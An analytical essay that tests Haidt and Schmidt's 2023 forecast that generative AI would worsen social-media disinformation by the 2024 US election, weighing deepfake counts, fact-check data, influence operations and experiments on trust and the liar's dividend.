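# Haidt and Schmidt's 2023 forecast that AI would worsen disinformation by the 2024 elections

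## What Haidt and Schmidt predicted in May 2023

On 5 May 2023, The Atlantic published *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic*, an essay by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They forecast that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) would sharply worsen the harms of social media within 18 months, by the US presidential election of November 2024. Those harms included disinformation, which is false information spread in order to deceive.

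Most later assessments found little AI-made deception in the 2024 elections and no sign that it changed a result. How far that counts against Haidt and Schmidt depends on what they predicted. They wrote mostly about trust, and did not predict that a deepfake would swing an election. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI, usually to show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

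Haidt recalled in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, a companion post in his newsletter, that Schmidt contacted him after reading a draft of his 2022 Atlantic article on social media and American institutions. They met for lunch in New York that October. Haidt, who teaches at New York University's business school, contributed his research on democracy and on teenagers' mental health. Schmidt, an engineer, had recently co-written a book on AI. In a passage cut from the first draft, Schmidt admitted that he had held "an overly rosy view of human nature" and had not understood how far social media could inflame tribal conflict. They concluded that AI would give every bad actor an army of assistants and supply each political camp with convincing video of the other side's wickedness.

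AI was advancing quickly when Haidt and Schmidt wrote. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they cited an estimate that it had 100 million users within 60 days. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed less than four months after ChatGPT. Fake photographs of New York police arresting Donald Trump and of the pope in a puffer jacket had just spread online.

### The argument

The essay centres on a remark by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, who told the journalist Michael Lewis in 2018 that the way to deal with the media was "to flood the zone with shit". Haidt and Schmidt concluded that propaganda does not have to convince anyone, because putting out enough content can leave people disoriented and distrustful. In 2020 Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had said that AI would soon let anyone use this strategy. Haidt and Schmidt thought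 that this was now possible, since making a realistic picture no longer took any skill or money.

Haidt and Schmidt knew that people saw through the Trump pictures almost at once, but thought this was irrelevant to their argument. They argued that the more fakes circulate, including harmless ones like the picture of the pope, the more people hesitate to trust anything and the freer they are to believe whatever suits them. Even a fake that everybody recognises would then do some damage, because it gives people another reason to doubt the next genuine picture. This is the strongest part of the essay and also the hardest to test, since a quick debunking does not count against it. But they did not defend the assumption that people who see many fakes trust all sources less, rather than falling back on the ones they already rely on.

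Haidt and Schmidt also had a more familiar worry, that some fakes would convince people. They wrote that still photographs were weak compared with the videos to come, in which public figures would do and say disgusting things in their own voices. They compared the effect to an optical illusion. A viewer might find a video hard to disbelieve even after learning that it is fake, just as someone who knows that two lines are the same length still sees one as longer. Because this harm comes from belief and the harm from flooding comes from doubt, we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

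Their second threat was manipulation by AI "super-influencers". They asked readers to imagine a casino that could build a separate slot machine for each customer, fitted to that person's tastes and weaknesses, and staff the floor with charming hosts modelled on the customer's friends and favourite actors. In their analogy, social media feeds were already the personalised slot machines, and AI would add the hosts. Most of their examples were commercial: the companion app Replika, Snapchat's chatbot, and a flirtatious assistant on a betting site. They wrote more briefly about politics, warning that other actors would send out AIs, some posing as humans, to influence people politically. Schmidt had already expressed a version of this view in a 2021 interview with The Atlantic, *Misinformation Is About to Get So Much Worse*. He described a system that learns a person's biases and uses them to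 anchor that person on a falsehood, and said that existing misinformation would look like "child's play" beside it.

Haidt and Schmidt also warned that AI would make social media more addictive and more harmful for adolescents. The fourth threat was that AI would strengthen authoritarian governments, which could use it to track their citizens and to manipulate both them and foreign enemies. They offered thinner evidence for this threat, citing the patriotic content on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the pro-Russian tilt of TikTok's Russian feed after the invasion of Ukraine. Both examples involve control over what a platform shows people, and neither depends on generative AI.

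To limit the damage, Haidt and Schmidt proposed five reforms: verify that a real person stands behind each account, and mark bots; label AI-made images and audio; open platform data to users, officials and researchers; make platforms liable for some of what they promote; and raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta product manager and long-standing collaborator of Haidt's, agreed with the diagnosis but thought the reforms were too weak. He argued in *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient* that bad actors will not label their own fakes, so it makes more sense to certify the origin of trustworthy material. He also wanted an account's reach to depend on its reputation, without identity checks. He thought researchers most needed the results of the platforms' own product experiments, and that regulators should hold companies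 to design standards similar to a building code. The age limit was the only reform he did not try to change. In his introduction to the reply, Haidt conceded that he should have taken more of this advice before publishing.

### The 18-month deadline

Haidt and Schmidt gave a date in only one sentence of their forecast. They listed the problems that social media was already causing, above all polarisation, social fragmentation, disinformation and poor mental health. They then asked readers to picture "some malevolent deity" who would turn up the dials on all these problems within 18 months, by the next US presidential election, and keep turning them up afterwards. Eighteen months from 5 May 2023 was 5 November 2024, which was election day.

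The wording is figurative, but they offered it as a summary of AI's coming effects, so it is fair to read it as a prediction. It is a loose one, because they gave no probability, no measure for any of the dials and no threshold for how far a dial had to turn. They come nearest to a probability at the end of the essay, where they call it "almost certain" that AI will make social media far more destructive, but they give no date for that. They were still clear that things would get worse and that every dial would move. Since the deity keeps cranking the dials, the election was the point by which things should have become noticeably worse, with more to follow. A deterioration that began only in 2026 would be in the predicted direction but too late for the forecast.

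In their essay, Haidt and Schmidt mentioned the election only as that deadline. They said nothing about who would win or whether a fake would decide the result.

Schmidt was blunter when he spoke alone. On 26 June 2023 he told CNBC that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess", according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*, and he blamed platforms that were cutting their content moderation teams. The same day he predicted at the Aspen Ideas Festival that every side, down to "every grassroots group and every politician", would use generative AI to harm opponents, as Axios reported in *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023). In October, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023), he told a Harvard audience that fake material would swamp the elections in India, Europe and the United States, potentially causing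 "an unmitigated disaster". In December, in *Eric Schmidt has a 6-point plan for fighting election misinformation*, Schmidt (2023) proposed technical steps, beginning with verifying human users, that he hoped would "stem the tide" before the vote.

Schmidt was less sure of the timing by 28 March 2024, when Hillary Clinton interviewed him at an event on AI and elections that Aspen Digital (2024) organised with Columbia University. He said the problem would get much worse over the next few years, "maybe, or maybe not by November ...", because AI could now write programs. He described a demonstration in which the user invents a typical voter, such as a Hispanic mother of two, builds an interest group around her, and has the computer write code that generates 500 variants of her, of different ages, races and backgrounds, all pressing the same cause. He said one person in a basement could do this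 in a day, and platforms would struggle to detect it.

He made that hedge more than seven months before the election, but it is still a different forecast from the one in the essay. At the same event he also said that emotion and powerful videos "drive voting behavior", as Aspen Digital reported in *A.I. Election Threat is Significant* (2024). This is about as close as he came to saying that fakes would change votes, and he didn't name any election result they would change.

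### Four claims and how to test them

The political part of the essay can be checked as four claims: that deceptive fakes would multiply, that trust would fall and confusion grow, that AI would manipulate individuals effectively, and that foreign and authoritarian influence would strengthen. All four could be true even if no election result changed. Testing each one requires a comparison with May 2023 and some reason to attribute the difference to AI, because distrust and polarisation may well rise in an election year without AI.

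The number of fakes is the easiest to check, because researchers and fact-checkers can collect misleading election material and work out how much of it AI produced. A steep rise by November 2024, with AI accounting for a good part of all election falsehood, would support the claim. Only a few scattered cases would count against it, as would a finding that deceivers mostly used cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing down or relabelling real footage. Such counts are somewhat narrower than the flood Haidt and Schmidt described, which also included innocent fakes like the pope's jacket.

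A count of fakes also leaves out how many people saw them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raised this in June 2023 in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They too expected many more deepfakes in the 2024 campaign. But they argued that getting a falsehood into people's feeds is much harder than making it, and that AI doesn't make this easier. Their example was a crude AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in 2023. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue verification mark on Twitter and other verified accounts shared it; an old photograph of a bombing could have worked as well. In February 2024, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, at Haidt's own business school, similarly ranked platforms' distribution of false and hateful content above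 its creation with AI as a threat to that year's elections.

The prediction about trust is harder to test. Repeated surveys could show people losing confidence in the news, in institutions or in one another, or becoming less able to tell real footage from fake. But Haidt and Schmidt wrote that trust would "continue to fall", so they thought it was already declining. A further fall at the same pace would therefore prove little. Stronger evidence would be a steeper fall, or experiments in which exposure to fakes makes people doubt genuine material. Stable trust would count against the prediction. Another sign would be growth in the liar's dividend, the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. It should grow as the public comes to expect fakes, even if few are in circulation.

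The natural measure of manipulation is a persuasion effect, the change in people's opinions that a message causes compared with a control group, often given in percentage points. If people who talk with a chatbot about politics shift their views by several points more than people who talk with it about something else, the chatbot can persuade. But Haidt and Schmidt predicted "widespread, skillful manipulation", which also requires someone to deploy such systems on large numbers of real voters, and those voters to pay attention. Strong laboratory results with little sign of use in the campaign would therefore only half support the prediction, while weak effects even under good conditions would refute it.

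The claim about foreign and authoritarian power concerns influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts by a state or group to shape a population's opinions. Evidence for the claim would have to show that these operations reached more people or had a larger effect than before. Showing that Russian, Chinese or Iranian operators used AI would not be enough, because they could use it and still reach almost nobody. The baseline is low, since Kapoor and Narayanan noted that studies had found no meaningful effect of Russia's social media accounts on attitudes or voting in the 2016 election. Haidt and Schmidt also had in mind what authoritarian governments would do to their own citizens, but an American election provides no evidence about that.

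## The case that the forecast failed: how little AI-made deception was found in 2024

By the end of 2024, several groups had counted the AI fakes in that year's elections and found far fewer than most commentators had expected. These counts are the main evidence against Haidt and Schmidt's claim that deceptive fakes would multiply. The number of fakes matters more here than their effect on votes because the forecast did not concern election results.

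### The counts

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that spreading a falsehood is much harder than making one, tested their view by examining every entry in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. They classed a false recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question, or a speech that a politician had openly translated with AI. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the campaign's material, not to mislead anyone. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams using politicians' likenesses, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

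Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. This shows that nobody needed AI to make these particular fakes, but it is weaker evidence about fakes made in large numbers, which is what Haidt and Schmidt were worried about. Ten thousand videos at a few hundred dollars each would cost millions. The small size of the database is better evidence against their forecast.

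The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, counted only fakes that had gone viral, and confirmed 16 in the British general election of July 2024, as the engineering body IET (2024) reported, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Most of the British fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024). In the United States, the institute found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation, in a passage quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2024). In May 2024, it had reported AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, as TechInformed noted.

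Other groups tested the forecast better by starting with false or viral material of every kind and working out how much of it AI had produced. The News Literacy Project, an American media-education charity, collected 941 falsehoods about the US presidential race. Its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* reported that AI was involved in 6% of them, or about 56. In 147 cases, people had asserted something false without offering any evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that cheap fakes in this collection outnumbered AI-made content by seven to one.

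Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported an even smaller share. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) put AI content on elections, politics and social topics at less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during 11 major elections, including those in the United States, India and Brazil. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had an interest in a reassuring figure and did not give the number of items behind it. But *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites similar shares from other sources. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts found AI misinformation in 1.35% of its 1,695 fact-checks, or about 23, and deepfakes made up an estimated 1.9% of the content that professional fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh.

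Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected WhatsApp messages from users in India who agreed to share them, rather than relying on fact-checkers, and examined the most widely spread. Of 1,858 viral messages, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. Simon and Altay list this as evidence about the 2024 elections, but at least some of the research is older. An earlier draft by Garimella, in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, used messages from August to October 2023, well before the campaign. Garimella gave a similar figure during the vote. In BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, he estimated that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated.

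These percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would make no sense. Still, all are in single digits, even though the collections come from different countries and selected their material in different ways. None of the percentages measures growth since May 2023. AI fakes almost certainly became more common, and Simon and Altay think there was probably more AI content in the 2024 elections than ever before. That increase fits the forecast in a narrow sense. But the great majority of the falsehoods in these collections did not depend on AI, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast that AI would sharply worsen disinformation by November 2024.

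The evidence on foreign influence operations is similar. In September 2024 the US intelligence community said that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of such operations, but that it had not seen AI "revolutionize" them. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that the major operations relied on actors more often than on AI. In one video, which analysts tied to a Russian network, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Meta took down about 20 new covert operations during the year, and Clegg wrote that AI had made such networks only incrementally more productive.

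Some operators did use AI heavily. The Russian operation Doppelganger promoted its imitation news sites with AI-made advertisements, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). Another operation, CopyCop, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a pro-Kremlin slant for British readers. Its operators left some of their prompts in the published articles. The articles attracted little engagement, although Russian influencers shared a few with tens of thousands of users. Haidt and Schmidt were therefore right that hostile states would adopt the technology, but there is little sign that it brought them a much larger audience by November 2024.

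### Three hard cases

A single fake could do great damage without changing the averages much, and three cases come up repeatedly. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. According to Tuquero, a street magician in New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. He also faced 13 felony charges, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025.

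The robocall is a good example of what Haidt and Schmidt feared, since one person with no special skill imitated a president for a few dollars. But Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *The apocalypse that wasn't*, thought it made little difference to the vote, and Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The call also stood out partly because nobody repeated it. If cost had been the main obstacle to this kind of deception, there should have been many more such calls by November.

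The Slovak case is more troubling. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. His side lost to the pro-Russian Robert Fico. The recording appeared within Haidt and Schmidt's 18 months. Nobody has shown that it changed the result, though it is often described as the first deepfake to swing an election. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, whom Simon and Altay quote, argue that distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling help explain both Fico's victory and the demand for such a message. It is therefore plausible that Fico would have won anyway, but to rule out an effect, researchers would need to know who heard the recording, who believed it and what they did afterwards.

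In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had taken seriously, had come first. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that used networks of accounts and paid influencers. The court referred to undisclosed use of AI and other digital technology, but did not base its ruling on any particular deepfake. It remains unclear what part, if any, generative AI played. The allegations were mainly about how supporters spread content, which they could have done whether or not the videos were made with AI. The vote also took place on 24 November, almost three weeks after the date in the forecast.

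### Why cheap production did not bring mass deception

Simon and Altay also see distribution as the main obstacle, because voters have limited time and attention. During a campaign, people already see more messages than they can take in, and each new fake has to compete with the rest. Most people also get their political news from a few sources they know, and posting a thousand fakes a day does not make an unknown account one of them. This argument does not address whether AI messages persuade people who do pay attention, which experiments are better suited to test.

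The Turing Institute's tracking of American fakes supports the point about attention. One of the most prominent was a parody video that used an AI imitation of Harris's voice. According to Gilbert + Tobin, its spread peaked only after Elon Musk reshared it, and the ten most influential accounts that spread it all belonged to prominent right-leaning figures who had shared misleading material before. Another video falsely showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the assassination attempt on Trump. The ten most influential accounts that spread it included three news organisations and a fact-checker, all of which reported that it was fake. Both videos spread through people and organisations that already had an audience, which AI could not have supplied.

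Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on demand. They argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe, so successful misinformation mostly reaches people who agree with it. These people don't examine it closely, and some will share it knowing it is false. Opponents will reject it however realistic it looks. An increase in supply therefore goes mainly to a small group of partisans who already consume plenty. For example, Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, spread the rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and AI images of it followed. The images gave supporters something to share but did not create the rumour.

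This also explains why cheap fakes were good enough. Someone cut the word "not" from a genuine speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so he appeared to predict victory for his rival, Narendra Modi. Someone else slowed a recording of Harris so she seemed to slur her words. People who already thought Gandhi was losing or Harris was drunk would not have found a deepfake more convincing. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checks suspicious recordings sent in by the public, reported many cheap fakes during the election and fewer deepfakes, though it saw more videos with synthetic audio added.

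The demand argument is persuasive for the United States, but it has limits. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it applied best to close, polarised races in which voters already hear plenty from both sides. Simon and Altay accept that a fake could matter more where little other information is available. They also concede that propagandists may switch from cheap fakes to deepfakes once a convincing deepfake takes only minutes to make. That would raise the share of misinformation made with AI without necessarily increasing the amount that people see or believe.

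A rival explanation is that people who used AI to make political content often chose not to deceive with it. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others trying to counter manipulation. In India they also spoke to people making the content, including influencers and political consultants. These creators used a lot of AI but often made it obvious, because a deceptive fake could lead to a defamation case or ruin a reputation built over years. One consultant said his team had "purposefully made it more cartoony" so that nobody would mistake an image for a photograph. He did not think this weakened the message, since viewers who liked the story did not care whether the picture was real.

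Daepp and colleagues think cost and distribution explain much less than Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay suppose. Indian campaigns got around the platforms' limits by hiring influencers, paying content farms and messaging voters on encrypted apps. Scam advertisements and sexual deepfakes have also spread widely, although their makers face the same competition for attention. Daepp and colleagues think the difference is that scammers are already breaking the law and have no public reputation to lose.

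The comparison with scams seriously weakens the claim that distribution was the only obstacle, but the two explanations are compatible. Hiring influencers costs money, so distribution still constrained anyone without a campaign budget. Fear of lawsuits cannot explain why anonymous trolls and foreign agencies had so little success with deepfakes, since Daepp and colleagues accept that such fears hardly restrain them. Their evidence also has a weakness, because creators talking to researchers have an obvious reason to present themselves as scrupulous. Even so, their findings suggest that Schmidt was half right when he predicted that every politician and grassroots group would use AI to harm opponents. Indian campaigns adopted AI eagerly, but they often used it to flatter their own candidates or translate their speeches.

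The warnings of 2023 may have helped to prevent the deception they predicted, if legal and social pressure kept it down. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told PolitiFact that public attention, new state laws and platform safeguards had all mattered. Meta rejected 590,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election. But Schneier and Sanders think the companies' own rules made little difference, because enforcement was poor and people used the tools for politics anyway. People could also download capable models and run them without any such rules, so safeguards seem unlikely to account for most of the shortfall.

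### What the counts miss

The counts include only what somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that WIRED's database might be missing many entries. They took some reassurance from the German Marshall Fund's list, which had 133 deepfakes from a slightly longer period. A separate database at Purdue is roughly similar in size. But these lists probably draw on much of the same press coverage, so they could have the same gaps.

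Fact-checkers' figures have a different problem, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine and tend to pick those that are spreading widely and that they can disprove. The share of their checks that involve AI therefore doesn't measure how much of what voters saw was made with AI. It could be too high, because deepfakes were a fashionable subject in 2024 and attracted scrutiny, or too low, because fakes that nobody suspects never reach a fact-checker.

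Even experts may fail to recognise a fake. Garimella and Chauchard had no automatic method that worked at scale, so they checked the viral messages by hand for signs such as strange textures and asked specialists for help. This would catch clumsy images more reliably than good ones. Videos made without AI can also be mislabelled, as when WIRED's database listed a video starring a hired actor as AI-generated. For images and video, the errors would have to be very large to change the overall finding. If AI had been used in a third of the News Literacy Project's 941 falsehoods, its staff would have missed more than four cases for every one they caught.

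AI-written text is a much bigger gap in the counts. A false sentence written by a chatbot looks like any other, so nobody can say how many of the 147 bare assertions a chatbot wrote. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT was useful for varying the wording of coordinated posts so that fact-checkers would not recognise them as spam. Daepp and colleagues call this "AIPasta" and also found it in Taiwan. The posts need not be false, so a count of fakes would miss them even if the counters knew who had written them. AIPasta is closer to the flooding Haidt and Schmidt described than any deepfake of a candidate is.

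Researchers also lack the data to see what happened on the platforms. Encrypted apps such as WhatsApp are mostly closed to them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 American election became clear only years later. In October 2024, the Atlantic Council thought there were almost certainly operations nobody had yet discovered.

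Simon and Altay agree that much better data is needed, but argue that if AI content had swayed voters en masse, even poor data would probably have revealed it, for example through results that departed from the polls or unusual patterns of voter engagement. This is a good reply to people who feared that deepfakes would decide elections, but a weaker one to Haidt and Schmidt, because a flood of AI content that left people confused and distrustful without changing their votes would not show up as a polling error. Simon and Altay concede something close to this, saying that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler influence, which is harder to detect.

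## The case that the harm was to trust, which counts of fakes do not measure

If flooding works by disorienting people, the small share of fakes in 2024 and the lack of any changed election result don't refute Haidt and Schmidt. People could have voted as they would have anyway while trusting the news less, feeling less sure what was real and disliking the other party more, none of which fact-checkers' databases record.

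Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, took roughly this view after the election. In Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, he said he had worried less about a single bombshell fake than about "death by a thousand cuts". He thought AI images had polluted the information environment until "people just started to give up", though he did not think they had changed the outcome. He offered no measurements to support this impression.

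An obvious difficulty is that fact-checkers found little AI-generated content, and a flood requires a lot of it. Defenders of the forecast can reply that those counts left out parodies and chatbot-written posts. They can also argue that people suspect AI more often than they encounter it. Motyl and Gurley's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites a survey in which 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content. If much of that content was not made with AI, the suspicion would itself be a harm, but one caused more by AI's reputation than by its output.

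### 215 incidents in 50 countries

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland, counted political uses of generative AI whether or not they were deceptive. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It lists 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced 25% of them, foreign actors 20% and other sources 9%, while 46% had no known source. According to the researchers, 69% had been described as harmful to the election.

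The incidents came from media reports around the world, and a scientific panel vetted them. An incident was therefore counted only if a reporter covered it, and "harmful" reflects how the reports portrayed it. Journalists tend to choose alarming cases. Researchers at New York University built their own archive of campaign material partly because, as they explained in Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, public accounts focused on the most harmful deepfakes and on national politicians. Campaigns also have little reason to disclose their routine uses of AI, which made it harder for DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* to count incidents in six countries. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* found no comprehensive data for the 2025 elections because news coverage had declined, so a lower count for that year might only reflect less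 reporting.

IPIE (2025) called the use of AI "widespread" when it announced the study, but a sceptic could point out that 215 incidents across 50 countries is only about four per country. Both readings are fair. The 80% measures how far the technology had spread, so a country with one AI-made advertisement counts as much as a country with dozens of deepfakes. The total measures how often journalists noticed the technology being used. According to CIVICUS, 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

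The study is good evidence that AI had reached most election campaigns by the end of 2024. But it did not measure trust, and IPIE accepted that AI's effect on any particular election was still hard to measure.

### Experiments on doubt

Experiments test something closer to the mechanism Haidt and Schmidt described. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) gave 951 Germans real or fake material as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and later told those who had received a fake that it was fake. Afterwards, these participants found audio-visual media in general less credible, whichever format they had received. People who had received real material did not lower their credibility ratings, but they too lost some confidence in their ability to tell real from fake.

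This result fits the essay well, because people lost trust when they learned that they had seen a deepfake. A fact-checker who exposes a deepfake may therefore also weaken trust in genuine footage. But the participants had first believed the deepfake, so the experiment did not test Haidt and Schmidt's bolder claim about fakes that people recognize immediately.

A much larger field experiment suggests that the loss of trust may be small, and that people don't necessarily respond by giving up on the news. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in early 2025 to give 17,199 readers one of two quizzes. One group had to identify AI-generated pictures, and the other had to name the countries where pictures were taken. The AI quiz was very hard. Readers got 28% of the answers right, when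 guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

Afterwards, they were more worried about misinformation than the other group, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news outlets and platforms fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, but they also trusted the Süddeutsche itself less. Even so, they visited its website 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, because about a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues think that a trustworthy outlet becomes more valuable when everything else becomes less reliable, even if readers trust it slightly less than before. In a further survey of a different sample in February 2026, the researchers found no significant effect on concern or trust.

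Simon and Altay use a similar argument against the fear that AI will "destabilise reality". They argue that people judge a video largely by who is showing it to them, so a poor recording from the BBC can convince them when a perfect one from a stranger does not. As fakes multiply, people may rely more on outlets they already trust. A flood of fakes would be most dangerous where people did not know whom to trust and could not control what they saw, but surveys find that many still turn to mainstream media despite low trust in it.

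The German newspaper's results support this reply, but mostly for people who already had a good source. About 94% of the quiz-takers were subscribers, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers visited no more than before. Someone who trusts a partisan influencer may also turn to that influencer when unsure what is real. That would be the social fragmentation Haidt and Schmidt expected. Simon and Altay are probably right that most people will not doubt everything, but people could still have fewer sources in common.

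### The liar's dividend

Fakes could also damage trust by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss true stories as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this excuse in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented statement from the politician calling the story fake, which either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. In most of the experiments, others saw no response from the politician.

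The excuse worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when it appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw the excuse. The excuse mostly failed against video, where only one of four comparisons showed a clear gain, of 0.14 standard deviations.

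These results only partly support Haidt and Schmidt. If deepfakes made the excuse believable, it should have worked at least as well against video as against text, which people have always been able to invent. Calling a story fake did not work significantly better than a plain denial. It also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, although only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no response trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall.

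However, Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data around the time ChatGPT appeared, and the public may have changed since. The one gain against video came in November 2022, in a repeat of an experiment that had found none in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Greater awareness could explain the different result, but so could the midterm elections, which had just taken place, or a different pool of participants.

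Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake clearly helped a politician more than apologising did. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, followed by an invented response. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at a little over 4 on a seven-point scale, against about 3 for those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. Part of the gap in ratings may be a penalty for confessing, since apologising means admitting the offence, and the participants were mostly students judging a politician they did not know. As in the American experiments, the false claim had no direct effect on trust in the media.

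The best-known real case comes from August 2024, when Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally near Detroit was made with AI. Supporters of the theory pointed out that the side of Harris's plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd, which thousands of people had seen and journalists had photographed. People doubted a genuine picture because they knew AI could have made it, much as Haidt and Schmidt had feared. The liar's dividend usually helps someone escape a scandal of their own, whereas Trump was attacking a rival's evidence. It is unclear whether he persuaded anyone who did not already distrust Harris.

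Tuquero describes two cases closer to the definition. Trump falsely said that a montage of his gaffes was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported his offensive comments on a pornography forum. Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but point out that politicians have always denied inconvenient evidence with whatever excuse was available. They think an audience's existing trust in the politician matters more than the excuse. Plain denials had similar results, which supports their view, at least for written evidence. They may be too confident about video, since a recording used to be much harder to deny.

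### Hostility without deception

Counts of deceptive fakes also leave out material that makes people angrier without fooling them. Daniel Schiff, who worked on the liar's dividend experiments, created the Purdue database of political deepfakes with Kaylyn Schiff and Christina Walker, and most of the cases in it were satire. But he told Tuquero that deepfakes had been used "seemingly quite effectively" to stir partisan hostility, by reinforcing images of Harris as a communist or a clown and of Trump as a fascist or a criminal.

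AI could plausibly have worsened polarisation in this way while deceiving hardly anyone. But a database of deepfakes only records what people made. To find out whether the images increased hostility, researchers would have to compare people who saw them with similar people who did not. The comparison would also need to include hostile material made without AI, because cartoonists and video editors had been portraying opponents as criminals long before 2023.

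### What surveys can and cannot show

Simon and Altay cited research showing that trust in institutions had been declining for decades and that trust in the news had also been falling. Only a steeper fall after May 2023 would therefore support the forecast. They found little evidence that generative AI had produced widespread doubt about all information, but noted that researchers had barely begun to study the question.

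Confidence in the vote count is an even worse guide, because it depends heavily on who wins. Supporters of the winner usually become more confident that officials counted the votes properly, and supporters of the loser less so. Republicans' confidence collapsed after Trump lost in 2020 and recovered after he won in 2024. Overall confidence was therefore higher after the 2024 election than after the 2020 one, but that isn't evidence that AI helped. If Harris had won narrowly, confidence might well have collapsed again, and many commentators would have blamed deepfakes.

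Politicians can also undermine confidence without AI. Trump repeatedly and falsely claimed that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. By October 2024, more than half of Americans were concerned about noncitizens voting, according to a poll that Tuquero cites.

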